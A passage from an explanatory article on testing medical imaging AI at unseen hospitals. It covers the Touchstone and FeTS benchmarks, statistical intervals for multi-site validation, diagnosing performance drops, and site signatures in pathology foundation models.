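In Touchstone, Bassi and colleagues kept the test scans and labels private and ran all the models themselves. Fourteen teams had trained 19 models to outline nine abdominal structures, such as the liver and pancreas, using the same 5,195 public CT scans from 76 hospitals. The 5,160 test scans came from Johns Hopkins Hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. Having each team train its own model also avoids a common bias in papers, where authors may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

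At Johns Hopkins, the best models all had average Dice scores of about 89 out of 100, and the weakest scored 73. In a second test, on 743 public scans from Basel, the best scored about 83 and the weakest 29. The weakest model's score for the right kidney fell from 90 at Johns Hopkins to 9 in Basel, a failure that a test at Johns Hopkins alone would have missed.

The Basel scans were not from wholly unseen hospitals, because 485 of the 1,228 scans in the full collection had entered another public dataset that became part of the training data. Bassi and colleagues excluded those 485 and tested on the rest. The Johns Hopkins scans are from an unseen hospital, but they cover only that hospital and two Siemens scanners.

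The arrangement is also slow, since each model has to be submitted, installed and run on thousands of scans. Bassi and colleagues worry that a benchmark that takes too much work won't attract many users. They have offered to give teams feedback on how variants of their models perform on the test data, and plan to release scores for individual cases. Both would help researchers understand failures but also let teams tune their models to the test set, so a later round would need new scans.

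#### FeTS

Many hospitals can't send their scans even to a trusted organiser. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge sent the models to the hospitals instead. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models that outline brain tumours on MRI. The test covered 2,625 cases at 32 institutions on six continents. Of these institutions, 24 had supplied no training data.

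Each team packaged its model as a *container*, which bundles it with all the software it needs. The organisers first ran the container on a few training cases to check that it worked and stayed within memory and time limits. The institutions then ran it on their own computers with a tool called MedPerf and returned the scores without sending the scans.

The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions. For comparison, two experts outlining the same tumour might score about 0.83 against each other. But the model's scores were clearly lower at several institutions, and it failed badly on individual cases even at some with good medians. These failures occurred both at new institutions and at those that had supplied training data. The top models performed similarly at any one institution, so choosing a different one would not have helped much at the difficult institutions.

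Setting up the software took several weeks, mostly because the organisers had to solve each hospital's technical problems by email and video call. Some hospitals' IT departments didn't allow Docker, the usual container software, so the organisers converted every submission to another format. Five institutions could run only some of the models, in part because older submissions didn't work with their graphics processors. Computing time was a smaller problem, because one processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours.

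The organisers also had little control over the labels. After the challenge, 16 institutions shared 1,201 of their cases, and a visual check found major errors in the reference outlines or images of 125 (10.4%). Excluding these cases didn't change the results significantly. Hospitals in the federation had produced the outlines by correcting the output of existing models, which had been trained on the same public collection as the competing models. Where an expert left a plausible error uncorrected, a competing model that made the same error would have scored better, and a visual check would not reveal the problem.

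Keeping the scans at the hospitals made failures harder to explain. In the cases they could inspect, Zenk and colleagues found that some models missed small separate tumours or mistook another disease for swelling around the tumour. For many of the other cases, they had scores but no images, and little information about the scanner or patient.

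## How many sites to test on and which figures to report

FeTS gave a separate score for each of 32 institutions, and even the top-ranked model did clearly worse at several of them. A test at one or two hospitals can't reveal that kind of variation. Developers therefore have to decide how many hospitals to include and how to summarise results that differ between them.

### Why 10,000 images can count as one

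Suppose developers test a model on 10,000 patients at one unseen hospital, 1,000 of them diseased, and get an AUROC of 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 0.88. That interval accounts for chance in which patients came to the hospital, but not in which hospital the developers picked. For a claim about new hospitals, the unit of sampling is the hospital, so this test has a sample size of one despite its 10,000 patients.

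CRUSADE, a risk score for patients with angina, shows how a single external validation can mislead. It uses clinical data rather than images, but the statistical problem is the same. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score's first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. Eight later validations gave AUROCs as low as 0.51. The average of all nine was 0.69, with a confidence interval (0.63 to 0.76) entirely below that of the first validation.

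### The average hospital and the next hospital

Now suppose the developers have five held-out hospitals, with AUROCs of 0.91, 0.88, 0.90, 0.79 and 0.87. The mean, m, is 0.87 and the standard deviation, s, is about 0.047. For k hospitals, the two intervals to report are:

95% confidence interval for the mean = m ± t × s / √k

95% prediction interval for a new hospital = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and is 2.776 for five hospitals. The confidence interval, about 0.81 to 0.93, is a plausible range for the model's average AUROC over many similar hospitals. The prediction interval, about 0.73 to 1, is a plausible range for the AUROC at the next hospital, and is more useful to a hospital considering buying the model. Its upper limit is capped at 1 because the formula gives 1.01 and AUROC cannot exceed 1.

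Both formulas assume the five hospitals are a random sample of the hospitals the claim covers. Developers often test where they have contacts, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the formulas give.

The next table shows how the intervals would change with the number of hospitals if the standard deviation stayed at 0.047.

| Hospitals | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for a new hospital |
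|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.12 | ±0.24 |
| 5 | ±0.06 | ±0.14 |
| 10 | ±0.03 | ±0.11 |
| 20 | ±0.02 | ±0.10 |
| 50 | ±0.01 | ±0.10 |

With three hospitals, the minimum the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests, the prediction interval is too wide to be much use. Beyond about ten hospitals, adding more makes the average more precise but barely narrows the prediction interval, because the remaining width comes from real differences between hospitals.

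Van Leeuwen and colleagues found differences of about this size when they analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 models that predict the course of heart and vascular disease. The standard deviation of a model's true AUROC between settings averaged about 0.055, so the prediction interval would be at least ±0.1 however many validations a model had. Half the models had only one validation. The spread may be different for imaging models.

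An AUROC can't exceed 1, and its distribution across hospitals is often skewed. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, recommend doing the calculation on the logit scale, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), and converting the result back. For the five hospitals, this gives a prediction interval of about 0.69 to 0.96, which needs no cap and has a lower minimum than the interval calculated on the original scale.

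### Allowing for sampling error within hospitals

The simple formulas ignore sampling error within each hospital. If Hospital 4 scored 0.79 on only 20 diseased patients, its true AUROC might be 0.87. A *random-effects meta-analysis* separates this kind of error from real differences between hospitals. It treats each observed AUROC, yᵢ, as the hospital's true AUROC plus sampling error with variance Sᵢ², and it treats the true AUROCs as varying around a mean with variance τ². Snell and colleagues describe the steps:

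1. Estimate Sᵢ² from each hospital's patients, and τ² from the spread that sampling error leaves unexplained. If all hospitals have the same S², then τ² = s² − S², or zero if that is negative.
2. Give each hospital the weight wᵢ = 1 / (Sᵢ² + τ²) and take the weighted mean, M. Its variance is V = 1 / Σwᵢ.
3. The confidence interval is M ± t × √(qV), where q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − M)² / (k − 1) and t has k − 1 degrees of freedom.
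4. The prediction interval is M ± t × √(τ² + V), where t has k − 2 degrees of freedom.

If each hospital's AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, τ² is 0.00225 − 0.0004 = 0.00185 and V is 0.00225 / 5 = 0.00045. With t = 3.182, the prediction interval is 0.87 ± 0.15, or 0.72 to 1 after capping. The table repeats the calculation with the same five AUROCs but smaller hospitals.

| Diseased and healthy patients per hospital | Standard error at each hospital | Estimated τ | Prediction interval |
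|---|---|---|---|
| 140 and 560 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 35 and 140 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| 23 and 90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 to 0.94 |

The confidence interval for the mean is 0.81 to 0.93 in every row, but the prediction interval narrows as the hospitals get smaller. Some narrowing is reasonable, since chance explains more of the spread when there are few patients. The bottom row is misleading, though, because five small samples aren't enough to show that hospitals are alike. The method sets τ to zero there only because chance could explain all of the spread.

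Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that standard methods often estimate τ as zero, and that prediction intervals based on fewer than five validations are usually much too narrow. One of their remedies is to use a value of τ from other models. Their value of 0.055 widens the interval in the bottom row to about 0.74–1.

### Pooled and within-site AUROC

These calculations all start with a separate AUROC for each hospital. Pooling the patients first would also compare diseased patients at one hospital with healthy patients at another, which is how the model in the earlier two-hospital example scored 0.72 without detecting any disease.

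Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose its AUROC is 0.90 at each of two equally large hospitals with the same disease rate, but one hospital's scanner raises every score, so that healthy patients there score about as high as diseased patients at the other. If the scores follow bell curves, the pooled AUROC is only about 0.82, even though the scanner difference doesn't affect how well the model ranks patients within either hospital.

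Matching patients can remove shortcuts inside a hospital, which within-site AUROC doesn't do. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give figures in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* for the hip-fracture model that failed once the analysis controlled for scanner type. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a random split. It fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the request.

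Many developers compute confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the existing one, with replacement. Drawing individual patients treats them as independent and ignores the differences between hospitals. For a claim about new hospitals, each draw should take whole hospitals and average their within-site AUROCs. The middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval. For the five hospitals it is about 0.83 to 0.90, narrower than the 0.81 to 0.93 from the t formula. With few hospitals, a bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty, so the t formula is safer.

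The choice of method also matters for confidence intervals within one hospital. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested common methods on 24 imaging tasks to see how often their intervals contained the true value. A reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and how it was averaged.

### The worst hospital

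An average can hide a hospital where the model fails, so developers should also report the lowest result. But the lowest of many results is partly low by chance. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.87 at every hospital, and each hospital tests it on 35 diseased and 140 healthy patients. The lowest of five results will be about 0.82 on average, the lowest of 20 about 0.80, and the lowest of 50 about 0.78.

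Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, analysed this problem for demographic groups, and their mathematics applies to hospitals too. On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so small groups make a model's performance look more uneven than it is. The gap between the best and worst groups is also biased upward. An ordinary bootstrap makes the problem worse because resampling adds more noise. Lum and colleagues propose a variance estimate that subtracts the noise from both the original sampling and the resampling.

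Models often perform worst at small hospitals. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* tested a model by leaving out one hospital at a time, and calibration looked good at all but the two smallest hospitals.

The random-effects model can adjust for this by moving each hospital's result towards the mean, so that only the fraction τ² / (τ² + Sᵢ²) of the original distance remains. If the hospital that scored 0.79 had 140 diseased and 560 healthy patients, its adjusted AUROC is 0.80, so most of the shortfall is probably real. If it had 35 diseased and 140 healthy patients, the adjusted AUROC is 0.85, and testers need more data from the hospital before concluding that the AI model fails there. The table of results should still include the unadjusted figure and its confidence interval.

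### Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold

Developers should report sensitivity and specificity for each hospital at the threshold they recorded before the test, with confidence intervals and the number of patients each figure is based on.

Even a threshold with a mathematical guarantee can fail at a new site. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) studied models that outline blood vessels in retinal photographs from three collections, taken with three different cameras. It set thresholds using a method that guarantees the expected share of missed vessel pixels stays below a chosen limit, provided that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A threshold calibrated at one site for a 15% limit missed 27% of vessel pixels at a harder site.

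Recalibrating the probabilities and then reapplying the method made no difference. Standard recalibration keeps pixels in the same order, so the threshold moves with the probabilities and selects the same pixels. Choosing the threshold again with as few as six labelled images from the new site did restore the guarantee.

### Calibration at unseen hospitals

Three figures are useful for measuring calibration:

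- The *observed/expected ratio* (O/E) is the number of diseased patients divided by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its probabilities. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk.
- The *calibration slope* is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if its probabilities are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.
- *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bands by confidence.

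Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration usually varies more between places than AUROC does. In one of their examples, researchers tested a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients. The prediction interval for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87 for AUROC but 0.23 to 1.89 for O/E. At the next hospital, the model might predict over four times the actual number of deaths, or only about half.

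Good average calibration can hide this variation. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data*, examined a model that predicts death from breast cancer. They defined good performance as an AUROC-type statistic of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The estimated chance of good performance in a new population was 22% for the original model and 67% after adjusting its baseline risk to that population.

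Many studies don't report calibration. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) reviewed 1,063 studies of AI prediction in neurosurgery and found a calibration result in only 36.2% of them.

### The breast ultrasound benchmark

Wang (2026), in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, measured both AUROC and calibration on unfamiliar data for networks that classify breast lesions as benign or malignant. Wang trained two types of network on each of four public datasets and tested them on new patients from the same dataset and on each of the other three. Each network used either the whole image or a crop around the lesion, and Wang repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

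Wang also tried *temperature scaling*, which divides the logit of every predicted probability by the same number, T. With T = 2, a prediction of 95% becomes about 81%. Wang chose T using only validation images from the training dataset, so the test dataset stayed unseen.

| Average result | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 | 0.719 |
| Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.723 | 0.635 |
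| Calibration error before scaling | 0.187 | 0.180 |
| Calibration error after scaling | 0.183 | 0.150 |

Calibration error was no higher on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, even though AUROC and accuracy fell. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on the unfamiliar datasets by 0.030 on average across 240 runs. That average includes 60 runs that had too few validation images to estimate the temperature and so kept their original probabilities. In the 180 runs where Wang applied scaling, the average reduction was about 0.04.

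Temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged. It also leaves a prediction of 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a model that overestimates everyone's risk because the disease is rarer at the new hospital.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. On the BUSI dataset, a network trained on crops from BUS-BRA, the largest dataset, had an AUROC of 0.905. The same type of network trained on whole images from BUS-UCLM, which has only 38 recorded patients, had an AUROC of 0.513. Leaving out every pairing that involved BUS-UCLM raised the external average from 0.719 to 0.761.

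Wang sensibly treated each pair of datasets as one observation, rather than counting every image or random seed. The best combination, a vision transformer with cropped images, had a mean external AUROC of 0.805 (confidence interval 0.762 to 0.848). These figures imply a prediction interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.96 for a new pair. This prediction interval may still be too narrow, because the 12 pairs come from only four datasets and so aren't independent. Cropping also relied on existing annotations, so someone would have to locate the lesion before the model could classify it.

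### How many patients each hospital needs

A common rule of thumb is to test on at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) treats this as only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and its patients. In its simulations, which tested a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients at a time, the apparent risk among patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from 0 to about 30%.

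In Riley and colleagues' method, developers first choose how wide each confidence interval should be. They then estimate the disease rate, the AUROC and the spread of predicted probabilities, calculate the number of patients needed for each measure, and use the largest number. A free package for Stata and R, pmvalsampsize, does the calculation. For a model predicting which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, Riley and colleagues assumed that 43% would deteriorate and that the AUROC would be 0.77. They needed 347 patients to estimate the AUROC and 423 for the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), but 949 for the calibration slope, including 408 who deteriorated.

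Rare diseases need far more patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of surgical risk, applied Riley's approach with an expected AUROC of 0.7 and a target interval of width 0.2 for O/E. It needed 416 patients at a rate of 50%, 1,538 at 20% and 18,839 at 2%. At the two lower rates, O/E determines the number, which is approximately:

n = (1 − p) / (p × SE²)

Here p is the disease rate and SE is the target standard error of ln(O/E), about 0.051 in this case. Developers can measure sensitivity and AUROC with fewer patients overall by including extra diseased patients, but they then need to correct O/E for the artificially high disease rate.

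These numbers apply to each hospital if developers want a precise result for each one. If they mainly want the average, it is better to spread the same number of patients over more hospitals. With a true standard deviation of 0.043 between hospitals, 3,500 patients would give a confidence interval for the mean AUROC of about ±0.06 if they came from five hospitals and about ±0.03 if they came from 20. The results for single hospitals would be much less precise with 20.

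### Missing intervals and doubtful claims

Research papers often omit any measure of uncertainty. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) checked all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one reported confidence intervals.

The team then estimated the missing intervals for 77 papers. The median width was 0.03 on the Dice scale, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up. In 64.9% of the papers, the runner-up's average lay inside the winner's interval. This result doesn't prove that the two methods performed equally well, because both ran on the same images and a direct comparison can be more precise.

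A follow-up study, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), allowed for this by estimating how closely the results of competing models usually agree. It covered 347 papers from the same conference, over 80% of which claimed to beat earlier methods. The estimated probability that the claim was false exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% and 25% of them, respectively. The agreement estimates came from other datasets, but the conclusion held when the team varied them.

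The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. Supporting a typical improvement of 0.01 would take at least eight times as many images for classification and about ten times as many for segmentation.

Those estimates don't include differences between hospitals. To test whether one model is better than another at new hospitals, developers can calculate the difference in AUROC at each hospital and apply the t formula to the differences. If the differences are 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01, the mean is 0.01, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.03, so the data don't establish which model is better.

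### A model results table

The table below gives invented sensitivity, specificity and O/E figures for the five-hospital example. Each hospital tested 140 diseased and 560 healthy patients, and the developers fixed the threshold on the training hospitals. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The summary rows use the simple formulas, with O/E on a log scale. The average specificity of 74% describes none of the hospitals well, since four are between 78% and 81% and the fifth is 52%.

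| Hospital | Scanner make | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0.91 (0.87–0.95) | 85% (78–90) | 80% (76–83) | 1.02 (0.88–1.18) |
| 2 | P | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) | 81% (74–87) | 78% (74–81) | 0.95 (0.82–1.10) |
| 3 | Q | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 82% (75–88) | 81% (78–84) | 1.05 (0.91–1.22) |
| 4 | R, not in training | 0.79 (0.75–0.83) | 86% (80–91) | 52% (48–56) | 0.62 (0.53–0.72) |
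| 5 | Q | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) | 79% (71–85) | 79% (75–82) | 1.08 (0.93–1.25) |
| **Mean** | | 0.87 (0.81–0.93) | 83% (79–87) | 74% (59–89) | 0.93 (0.70–1.23) |
| **Prediction interval for a new hospital** | | 0.73–1 | 73–92% | 36–100% | 0.46–1.86 |
| **Worst hospital** | | 0.79 (Hospital 4) | 79% (Hospital 5) | 52% (Hospital 4) | 0.62 (Hospital 4) |

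## Finding out why performance fell

In the results table for the five-hospital example, Hospital 4 has an AUROC of 0.79, while the other four hospitals average 0.89. The scanner is an obvious possible cause, because only Hospital 4 uses a make that was absent from training. But Hospital 4 might also label its scans differently or see patients at an earlier stage of disease, and training on more scanners would fix neither problem.

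### Ruling out causes one at a time

The developers can test four explanations in turn: labels and inclusion rules, prevalence, disease severity, and acquisition. They check labels first because every later step relies on them, and acquisition last because testing it properly may require new scans. The table continues the invented example.

| Step | AUROC at Hospital 4 | Gap to the other hospitals |
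|---|---|---|
| Original result | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Correct the labels and inclusion errors | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Reweight for prevalence | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Match on disease severity | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Allow for the scanner | 0.88 | 0.01 |

To check the labels, radiologists re-read a random sample of scans from Hospital 4 and from a hospital where the model did well, in mixed order and without seeing the model's scores. If they find a problem, they re-read the rest. The developers also check that Hospital 4 followed the same inclusion rules as the other hospitals. For example, it may have sent follow-up scans of patients already on treatment, while the others sent only first scans. Here, correcting the labels and the inclusion errors closes 0.03 of the gap.

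Reweighting makes the disease rate the same at every hospital. If 10% of Hospital 4's patients had the disease and 20% did elsewhere, each diseased patient at Hospital 4 would count as 20/10 = 2 patients, and each healthy one as 80/90, or about 0.89. Reweighting can change accuracy, precision and O/E, but not AUROC, sensitivity or specificity, so a difference in disease rate alone can't explain a fall in any of those last three.

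Differences in disease severity can change AUROC. Because AUROC is an average over diseased patients, the developers can calculate it separately for each stage and combine the results in any proportion. Suppose 75% of Hospital 4's diseased patients are at an early stage, with an AUROC of 0.78, and 25% are at an advanced stage, with an AUROC of 0.94. Its overall AUROC is 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.82. If half the diseased patients at the other hospitals are at an early stage, the matched figure for Hospital 4 is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.86. The stage should come from a biopsy or other record if possible, because a new scanner could also change how advanced the disease looks. Healthy patients may need matching too, since old scars or other illnesses can resemble the disease.

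The last 0.03 isn't necessarily due to the scanner, because it includes the effects of everything the developers haven't measured. Testing the scanner's effect directly requires imaging the same patients on both scanners, as in the paired designs for scanners and protocols. If AUROC is 0.02 lower on make R than on make Q for patients who had both scans, the scanner accounts for most of that 0.03. Paired scans can also show whether make R raises every patient's score, which would explain why specificity at Hospital 4 was only 52%.

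These amounts are rough. The confidence interval for Hospital 4's original AUROC ran from 0.75 to 0.83, which is wider than the change at any single step in the table. The share assigned to each cause can also depend on the order of the steps, which is why Gordaliza and colleagues averaged over every possible order in their study of multiple sclerosis lesions.

### A challenge where external scores rose

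The same questions arise when a model does better at a new hospital. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition task in which teams had to recognise six findings on chest X-rays, including scoliosis (a curved spine) and goitre (an enlarged thyroid), without training on labelled examples of them. The training images came from PadChest, the Spanish collection. The internal test set had 305 other PadChest images, and the external test set had 79 images from the NIH.

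The main measure was mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision over all thresholds and averages it over the findings. All three teams had a higher mAP on the NIH images.

| Team | mAP, PadChest | mAP, NIH | AUROC, PadChest | AUROC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| Second | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| Third | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

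AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, rose for only one team. This suggests that prevalence contributed to the rise in mAP, and the two test sets did have very different mixes of findings. To see roughly how large the effect could be, suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for every finding in both sets.

| Finding | Share of PadChest images | Share of NIH images | Precision, PadChest | Precision, NIH |
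|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 80.3% | 35.4% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Goitre | 8.2% | 13.9% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Bulla (an air pocket in the lung) | 4.9% | 26.6% | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 3.3% | 19.0% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| **Average** | | | **0.33** | **0.44** |

The model performs equally well at both sites, but its average precision rises by 0.11, about as much as the largest rise in the challenge. The sixth finding, infarction, is missing from the table because the PadChest test set had no cases of it.

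The datasets differ in labelling and selection as well as prevalence. The PadChest labels came from radiologist-reviewed reports, which the organisers translated into the challenge's categories, while radiologists labelled the NIH images directly using the six definitions. The organisers also kept only NIH images in which radiologists confirmed at least one of the findings. Dong and colleagues suspect that this favoured textbook cases. That may be true, but the first two readers disagreed about 49 of the 79 images, so many can't have been obvious.

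The NIH X-rays were also more often taken from front to back (about 18%, compared with under 2% of the PadChest ones), and their files had about a seventh as many pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the gap solely to the centre. The 79 external images, one of which showed osteopenia, are too few to match the two sets on all these factors.

### Balanced and reversed test sets

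Developers can also test whether a model relies on the site signature if their test data include diseased and healthy patients from each training hospital. They do this by changing the proportion of diseased patients from each hospital. In the earlier two-hospital example, where the model recognised only the hospital, they could draw two more test sets from the same 2,000 patients.

| Test set | Hospital A, diseased / healthy | Hospital B, diseased / healthy | AUROC of the hospital-only model |
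|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 / 700 | 50 / 950 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 50 / 450 | 50 / 450 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 35 / 665 | 50 / 117 | 0.28 |

The hospital gives no clue to the diagnosis in the balanced set and a misleading one in the reversed set, where the disease rate is 5% at A and 30% at B. A model that ignored the hospital would score about the same on all three sets if the two hospitals' patients were equally hard to diagnose.

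Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used this design to compare ways of preventing shortcuts. Their shortcuts were the patient's sex and an artificial image filter, but the same logic applies to hospitals. For chest X-rays, they chose training images in which the patient's sex correctly predicted pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) 95% of the time.

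After ordinary training, the network had an AUROC of 0.79 on the original test set, 0.79 on the balanced set and 0.46 on the reversed set, so only the reversed set exposed the shortcut. Müller and Berens then rebalanced the training data by repeating images of the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis, and the three scores became 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84.

For retinal scans, the shortcut was a filter that removed a narrow band of detail from the image. An ordinary network scored 0.99 on scans without the filter, 0.92 on the balanced set and 0.74 on the reversed set, though the last figure varied a lot between training runs.

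A 95% link between a hospital and a diagnosis is extreme, although some COVID-19 collections came close. Weaker links can also matter, since several of the remedies improved the reversed score on the chest X-rays even when the link was between 70% and 85%.

### Predicting the hospital from the features

Developers can test whether a network's features (the numbers it turns each image into) contain a site signature. They freeze the network and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the hospital from the features. The hospitals should have similar disease rates, because otherwise the probe could beat chance just by recognising the disease.

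*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) used probes to test whether medical centre and cancer type could be identified from ten pathology foundation models. The test set was 2,000 small tissue patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five contributing centres. Always guessing the same centre, or guessing the centre from the cancer type alone, would be right at most 25% of the time. The probes identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but identified the cancer type, which is what a pathologist would care about, with only 69% to 83% accuracy.

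### The robustness index

A probe can detect a site signature without showing how strongly it shapes the features. To measure this, de Jong and colleagues proposed the *robustness index*, which is based on each patch's nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. Suppose a tumour patch from Hospital A has the following ten nearest neighbours.

| | Hospital A | Other hospitals |
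|---|---|---|
| **Tumour** | 4 | 3 |
| **Normal** | 2 | 1 |

The original index divides the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital. Here, that is (4 + 3) / (4 + 2), or about 1.17. A value above 1 means that the model groups patches more by biology than by hospital. De Jong and colleagues used 50 neighbours and added up the counts over all patches before dividing. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

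A later version of the index ignores neighbours that match the patch on both class and hospital, or on neither, because they don't reveal which of the two made the patches similar:

Robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same class and come from other hospitals, and OS is the number that have another class and come from the same hospital. In the example, the index is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The index ranges from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two kinds of neighbour are equally common. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

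De Jong and colleagues also linked the site signature to mistakes. They classified each patch by a vote of its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that voted for a wrong cancer type. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre.

### PathoROB

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, built a public benchmark called PathoROB around the later version of the index. It covers 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue, from 34 medical centres. They tested 20 foundation models and found robustness deficits in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

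The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, reports that probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a model that classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence, because the patch came from a hospital the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue. The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), also tested whole-slide predictions, searches for similar cases and clustering. It concludes that features with a strong site signature can cause major diagnostic errors.

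Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Kömen and colleagues tried correcting the stain colours and adjusting the features to remove differences between hospitals. Even together, these corrections reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

A patch contributes nothing to the index if none of its nearest neighbours is of the SO or OS kind, a weakness that Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. On PathoROB's Camelyon data, with 11 neighbours per patch, only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model. Two models' scores may therefore be based on different patches.

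Their alternative gives every patch a score. It takes the average distance to the five nearest SO patches, d(SO), and to the five nearest OS patches, d(OS), however far away they are:

Margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

If the SO patches are at an average distance of 0.2 and the OS patches at 0.3, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means that patches of another class from the same hospital are closer than patches of the same class from elsewhere. On Camelyon, 13 of 20 models had a positive median margin. Even for Virchow2, which had one of the two highest medians, 13% of patches had a margin of zero or below, so there can still be a group of patches at risk when the median is high.

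### Fine-tuning for a better index

Further training can raise the index a lot. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, July 2026) raised the average for ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, and from 0.02 to 0.70 on the Camelyon part of the benchmark. The older Phikon reached only 0.63. All ten models also improved on average across 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, which suggests that removing the signature did not erase much useful biological information.

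Filiot and colleagues work for a company and don't explain the fine-tuning method in their paper, so other groups can't repeat it. They acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well a diagnostic model performs on data from a new laboratory.

A follow-up from November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), does publish its method. It trains a model on matching pieces of tissue under different stains and scanners, and rewards it for giving them similar features. Seven models reached an index of 0.84 to 0.91 on PathoROB, but the team also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, so it was no longer an unseen test. Better evidence comes from 38 slide-level tasks that were not used in that choice. Results on these improved for all seven models, although calibration got worse for several.

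### Encoded or used?

One objection to probes and the robustness index is that a model's features can contain the hospital's signature without the diagnosis depending on it. This may have been true of Rafferty and Rajan's chest X-ray models.

Results from Müller and Berens support this objection. They measured how accurately a probe could identify the shortcut from the features used for each diagnosis, where guessing would give 50%. The table compares the probe's accuracy with AUROC. It also includes a third task, classifying handwritten digits, where the shortcut was line thickness.

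| Task and training method | Probe accuracy for the shortcut | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ordinary | 85% | 0.79 | 0.46 |
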